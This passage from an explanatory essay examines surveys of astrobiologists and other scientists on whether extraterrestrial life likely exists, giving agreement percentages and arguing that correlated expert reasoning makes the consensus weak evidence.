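One weakness of the system is that people can judge the same evidence very differently. When Vickers and others applied it to the claim that life probably exists elsewhere, an anonymous reviewer told them the evidence was effectively zero. They asked four researchers in Edinburgh, who discussed the claim for about 20 minutes and gave it 7 out of 10. The four counted indirect evidence, such as the number of habitable places, and rated the claim that life is *likely* to exist, not that it does. Even so, the gap between 0 and 7 is too wide to conclude much from the rating.

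### What scientists agree about

For *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (2025), Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked astrobiologists in 2024 whether each of three kinds of life is likely to exist somewhere in the universe.

| Kind of life | Astrobiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Life of at least a basic kind | 86.6% |
| Organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria | 67.4% |
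| Organisms with cognitive abilities like ours or better | 58.2% |

Fewer than 2% disagreed about basic life, and 10.2% disagreed about intelligent life. (Hughes reports the 58.2% as the figure for complex or intelligent life, which merges two separate questions.) Agreement fell more between the first and second questions than between the second and third, so respondents seem to think complex life is a bigger step than intelligent life.

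The first survey went to 1,176 astrobiologists, of whom 521 replied. Vickers and his team also surveyed scientists in other fields, and 88.4% of the 534 who replied agreed that at least basic extraterrestrial life likely exists. Physicists and biologists gave similar answers. This is reasonable evidence that the result doesn't just reflect astrobiologists' enthusiasm for their subject. However, 2.4% of the other scientists strongly disagreed, compared with 0.4% of astrobiologists.

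Vickers and colleagues conclude that the survey justifies at least moderate confidence that basic life probably exists elsewhere. In his own article, Vickers suggests also reporting a figure without the 60 neutral answers, which raises agreement to 97.8%. He argues that "neutral" is a safe choice because nobody who picks it can be proved wrong. But it is also the right choice for anyone who thinks we should suspend judgement, so leaving these answers out removes the people who object most to asking for a verdict.

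The question is also easy to agree with because it covers the whole universe. Anyone who believes the universe is infinite should agree, even if they think life arises only once in a trillion galaxies. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether astronomers are likely to find life.

Agreement among experts is good evidence when they have reached the same conclusion from different observations. If 500 people read the same thermometer, their agreement shows that they read it correctly, but not that the thermometer works. The astrobiologists are all reasoning from the same single origin of life and the same large number of planets. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the formula for repeated evolution on one planet implies that, roughly, 521 experts provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

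Their agreement still suggests that people who know a lot about chemistry, planets and biology have found no convincing reason to think life could start only once. But it doesn't establish that p is above one in 10^20, because none of them has been able to measure p.

Astrobiologists were much more cautious when Vickers and colleagues later asked about the claims about K2-18b and Mars. They had particular observations to assess and could disagree about how good they were. Their agreement about a well-studied detection would be much better evidence of alien life than their agreement that it probably exists somewhere.
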